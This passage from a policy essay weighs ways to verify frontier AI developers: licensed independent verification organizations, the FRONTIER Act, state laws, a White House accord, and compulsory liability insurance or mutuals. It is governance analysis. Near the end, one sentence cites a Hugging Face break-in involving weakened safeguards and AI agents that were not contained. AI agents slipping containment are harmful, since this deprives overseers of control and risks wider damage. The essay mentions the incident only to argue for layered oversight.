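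There may also be too few IVOs. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing an IVO with room for a client. If that IVO could serve only one of five developers, the Under Secretary would be under pressure to license weaker applicants so that the other four could comply. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

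### Certificates that help in court

A state can reward developers that accept inspection instead of punishing those that refuse. California's SB 813 would have protected a developer from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) if it met standards set by a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. Weil reports that the bill failed in this year's session but expects similar ones to return. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), backed SB 813. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification.

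Connecticut passed a milder version in the spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but would not protect them completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

Weil objects that a liability shield replaces a broad reason to prevent harm with a narrow reason to meet the standard. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million a year and would prevent $10 million in expected harm, but the standard doesn't include it. A developer that had to pay for the harm would take the precaution, while a fully shielded one would save nothing by doing so. This lost incentive matters less for harms that would bankrupt the developer, because liability already gave it too little reason to prevent them.

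A liability shield also gives riskier developers more reason to apply. Suppose a safer developer would owe an average of $5 million a year in court-ordered damages and a riskier one $20 million. A complete shield is worth four times as much to the riskier developer, whereas an insurer that sets prices by certificate gives both the same discount. If certification costs $1 million, the riskier developer would apply for the shield even if it had only a 6% chance of passing by mistake. Connecticut's more limited help is worth less to both developers, but still four times as much to the riskier one. If a certificate cut expected damages by a quarter, it would save the safer developer $1.25 million and the riskier one $5 million.

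Separation would then depend almost entirely on how accurate the IVOs are, and the companies that want certificates would choose and pay the IVOs. Connecticut's pilot might at least show how often IVOs fail applicants, if the state learns about failures as well as passes.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement from September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, though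 its text leaves open turning the promises into law later.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the agreement. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Zuckerberg had sent a draft round beforehand, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had looked for support among the guests, so Microsoft and Amazon may well have had the chance to sign. It isn't clear whether they declined or weren't asked, so an insurer or customer shouldn't treat their absence as a refusal.

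The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the six signatories would each form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses weaker wording for the board committees, saying the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January.

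Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so they could agree on the fee and scope before anyone knows what the auditors will be checking. Each company will also write its own standards.

The accord doesn't define who may be an auditor or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and have it check only a few of them. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules favouring accredited auditors, but the warning follows from the accord's wording. Whom each developer hires, and what it lets them see, will be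 more informative than whether it hired someone by the deadline.

| | Who must accept inspection | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the report | What passing earns | What refusal costs | Does the auditor pay if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500m | Developer | State officials; the public, with redactions | Compliance with the law | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation | — |
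| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | Federal officials and participating states; the public, with redactions | Compliance | Up to $1m a day | — |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal regulator directly; the public, with redactions | Compliance | Up to $1m a day | Almost never, but it can lose its licence |
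| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | — | Some help in court | Loss of that help | No |
| SB 813 (failed) | Nobody | Developer | — | A liability shield | Loss of the shield | No |
| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise | Developer | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing specific | No penalty | — |

Dashes mark points that the available summaries of the laws do not settle. For Connecticut and California, the last column follows Weil, who argues that nobody in the IVO model stands to lose money when a developer causes harm.

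### Licensed private regulators

The idea of IVOs comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal for "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which one. Dean Ball, another supporter of private governance, proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision and that Fathom turned into model legislation.

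Supporters of private regulation argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. They say private regulators could specialise and compete to find better ways of testing. For example, a government could set a goal of reducing thefts of model weights, then let one regulator use surprise break-in attempts while another monitored servers continuously.

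Weil thinks the competition would make private regulators more lenient. An IVO depends on developers for repeat business, so it has a reason to grade them gently, and developers can shop around for one that does. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for a good rating. The problem could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. An IVO with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

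Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily. Weil replies that spotting a lenient IVO takes the same expertise that the government is assumed to lack. If officials could check difficult technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies, there would be much less need for IVOs.

This reply is only partly convincing. Officials could repeat a few important tests from each IVO's work, which would take the same skills but far fewer people. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked only a fifth of auditors' readings, though other reforms helped too. The government would still have to hire some first-rate experts, and Weil's criticism would apply to a licensing system without them.

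Taking the choice of IVO away from developers would also help. The Under Secretary could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a central fund financed by developers. The FRONTIER Act does neither, but a short amendment could add both. IVOs could still compete for licences by offering better methods.

### Insurers as the verifiers

Weil would instead require frontier developers to buy liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers. An insurer could hire the experts an independent verification organization (IVO) would have hired, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Developers would get no immunity. Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

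A policy would cover the whole company, usually for a year at a time. Ordinary model updates wouldn't need a new policy, but a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights or an unexpected ability would lead the insurer to reassess the risk. The insurer could require the developer to fix a fault to keep its cover. If a developer couldn't afford its premium, Weil would regard the resulting slowdown as the system working properly.

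An insurer is safer to rely on than an auditor with no financial stake, because the insurer has to pay claims. However, developers could shop around for the most optimistic insurer. That insurer's mistakes would eventually cost it money, which is an advantage over IVOs, but the losses could come too late to prevent an accident.

Weil also says, probably too optimistically, that the government wouldn't need to judge which models are safe. Someone has to decide whether a developer must carry $1 billion or $20 billion of cover, and that decision depends on how much harm its models could do. Officials could use a simple rule based on computing power, but this would treat careful and careless developers alike.

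Trout's narrower proposal would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not everyday failures, and would encourage the industry to form a specialised insurer or mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers), because that would let the largest companies avoid outside scrutiny.

A mutual would also make shopping around much harder if every developer had to join the same one. Suppose five developers own it equally and it promises to pay up to $20 billion for an accident at any of them. Each would bear $4 billion of a full claim, so an accident at one could cost the other four a total of $16 billion. They would want strict inspections, though each would also have to undergo them.

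The interests of an AI mutual's members would match the public's only up to the policy limit. Members might also vote for weak standards if all of them wanted to move quickly, or use safety rules to keep out a new competitor. The nuclear industry's mutual works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant, and an AI mutual would probably need a similar regulator. The mutual's inspectors would also learn members' secrets, so members would have to trust it not to share them.

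### Harms too large to insure

Compulsory insurance is hardest to make work for catastrophes that would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks and proposes other tools, including shared liability, public money and punitive damages. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

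Under shared liability, every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, much as American nuclear operators do. A developer with $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance could pay only $40 billion of a $200 billion loss. If four other developers each had to contribute $15 billion, victims would receive $100 billion, half of their losses.

The effect on prevention could be more important. If each developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing such an accident, each would pay an average of $60 million a year for the others' accidents. An inspection programme that halved everyone's risk would save each developer $30 million a year, plus $10 million because it would be less likely to lose its own assets. Unlike a single nuclear operator, a developer might therefore pay for a $35 million programme even if nobody else contributed.

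But shared liability would punish careful developers for a careless one's accident. The $15 billion bill would also arrive just after an AI disaster, when customers might be leaving and stock prices falling, so some developers might be unable to pay it. Basing each developer's payment on computing power or revenue would keep smaller companies from owing as much as larger ones, but it wouldn't stop developers from helping each other hide faults that could lead to a joint bill.

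For larger losses, Weil suggests a public backstop modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks. That programme has a limit of $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States by the estimate Weil uses. Congress could set a higher limit for AI.

A backstop helps victims but does nothing by itself to prevent accidents. If the government provided it free or charged every developer the same fee, the backstop would resemble the state clean-up funds that gave petrol stations little reason to replace old tanks. The government could charge riskier developers more, but it would then have to judge their risk, a task that compulsory insurance was supposed to spare it.

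Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's losses, meant to punish) after near misses, before a catastrophe happens. The amounts would reflect the disaster the developer nearly caused. Suppose a developer's practices create $200 million a year in expected catastrophic harm, with a 2% chance each year that a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit. Damages of $10 billion per case would make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected harm. A company with $20 billion could pay that, but not the full damages from a catastrophe.

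A court would find it very hard to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. The US Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, nine times that would be $450 million, a small fraction of $10 billion. Courts may also consider the harm that could have happened, which might allow larger awards, but they might not allow $10 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to conceal near misses, so the idea depends on inspectors or employees who can report them safely.

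Weil points out that the weakened safeguards and failure to contain AI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in could also lead to much worse accidents. This is a good argument for insurance as one layer of protection, but public inspectors would still have to look for dangers that affect only losses above the policy limit.

### Who volunteers and where auditors go

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require inspection for developers above a certain size, so insurers and customers would have to judge those developers by their inspection reports, not by their willingness to be inspected. SB 813 would have kept inspection voluntary, and Connecticut does, but the prospect of help in court attracts risky developers as well as safe ones. The accord is also voluntary, but six companies signed it together, so it is hard to tell which were reluctant.

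A compulsory system can still let developers voluntarily signal how safe they are. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a developer could choose a private regulator known for being strict. Under Weil's, it could buy more than the minimum cover or publish its premium. Trout's mutual could publish a grade for each member if the members agreed.

None of these laws or proposals fully adopts the last step of the chemical-plant plan, in which government auditors concentrate on companies without certificates. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act choose which companies to audit by size, and the federal bill adds assessments after a serious incident or a major change to a model. Connecticut and SB 813 give certified companies an advantage in court but don't send inspectors to the others. Under Weil's proposal, insurers would send their own experts to the customers most likely to cost them money, up to the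 limits of their policies.

Size is a better guide than certification for frontier developers, but certification is more useful for sorting the many smaller companies that build on their models. Connecticut could test certification cheaply by having its consumer-protection department inspect a random sample of these smaller companies, both with and without certificates. The inspections would show whether the IVOs do their job well and whether companies that don't seek certification are more dangerous.
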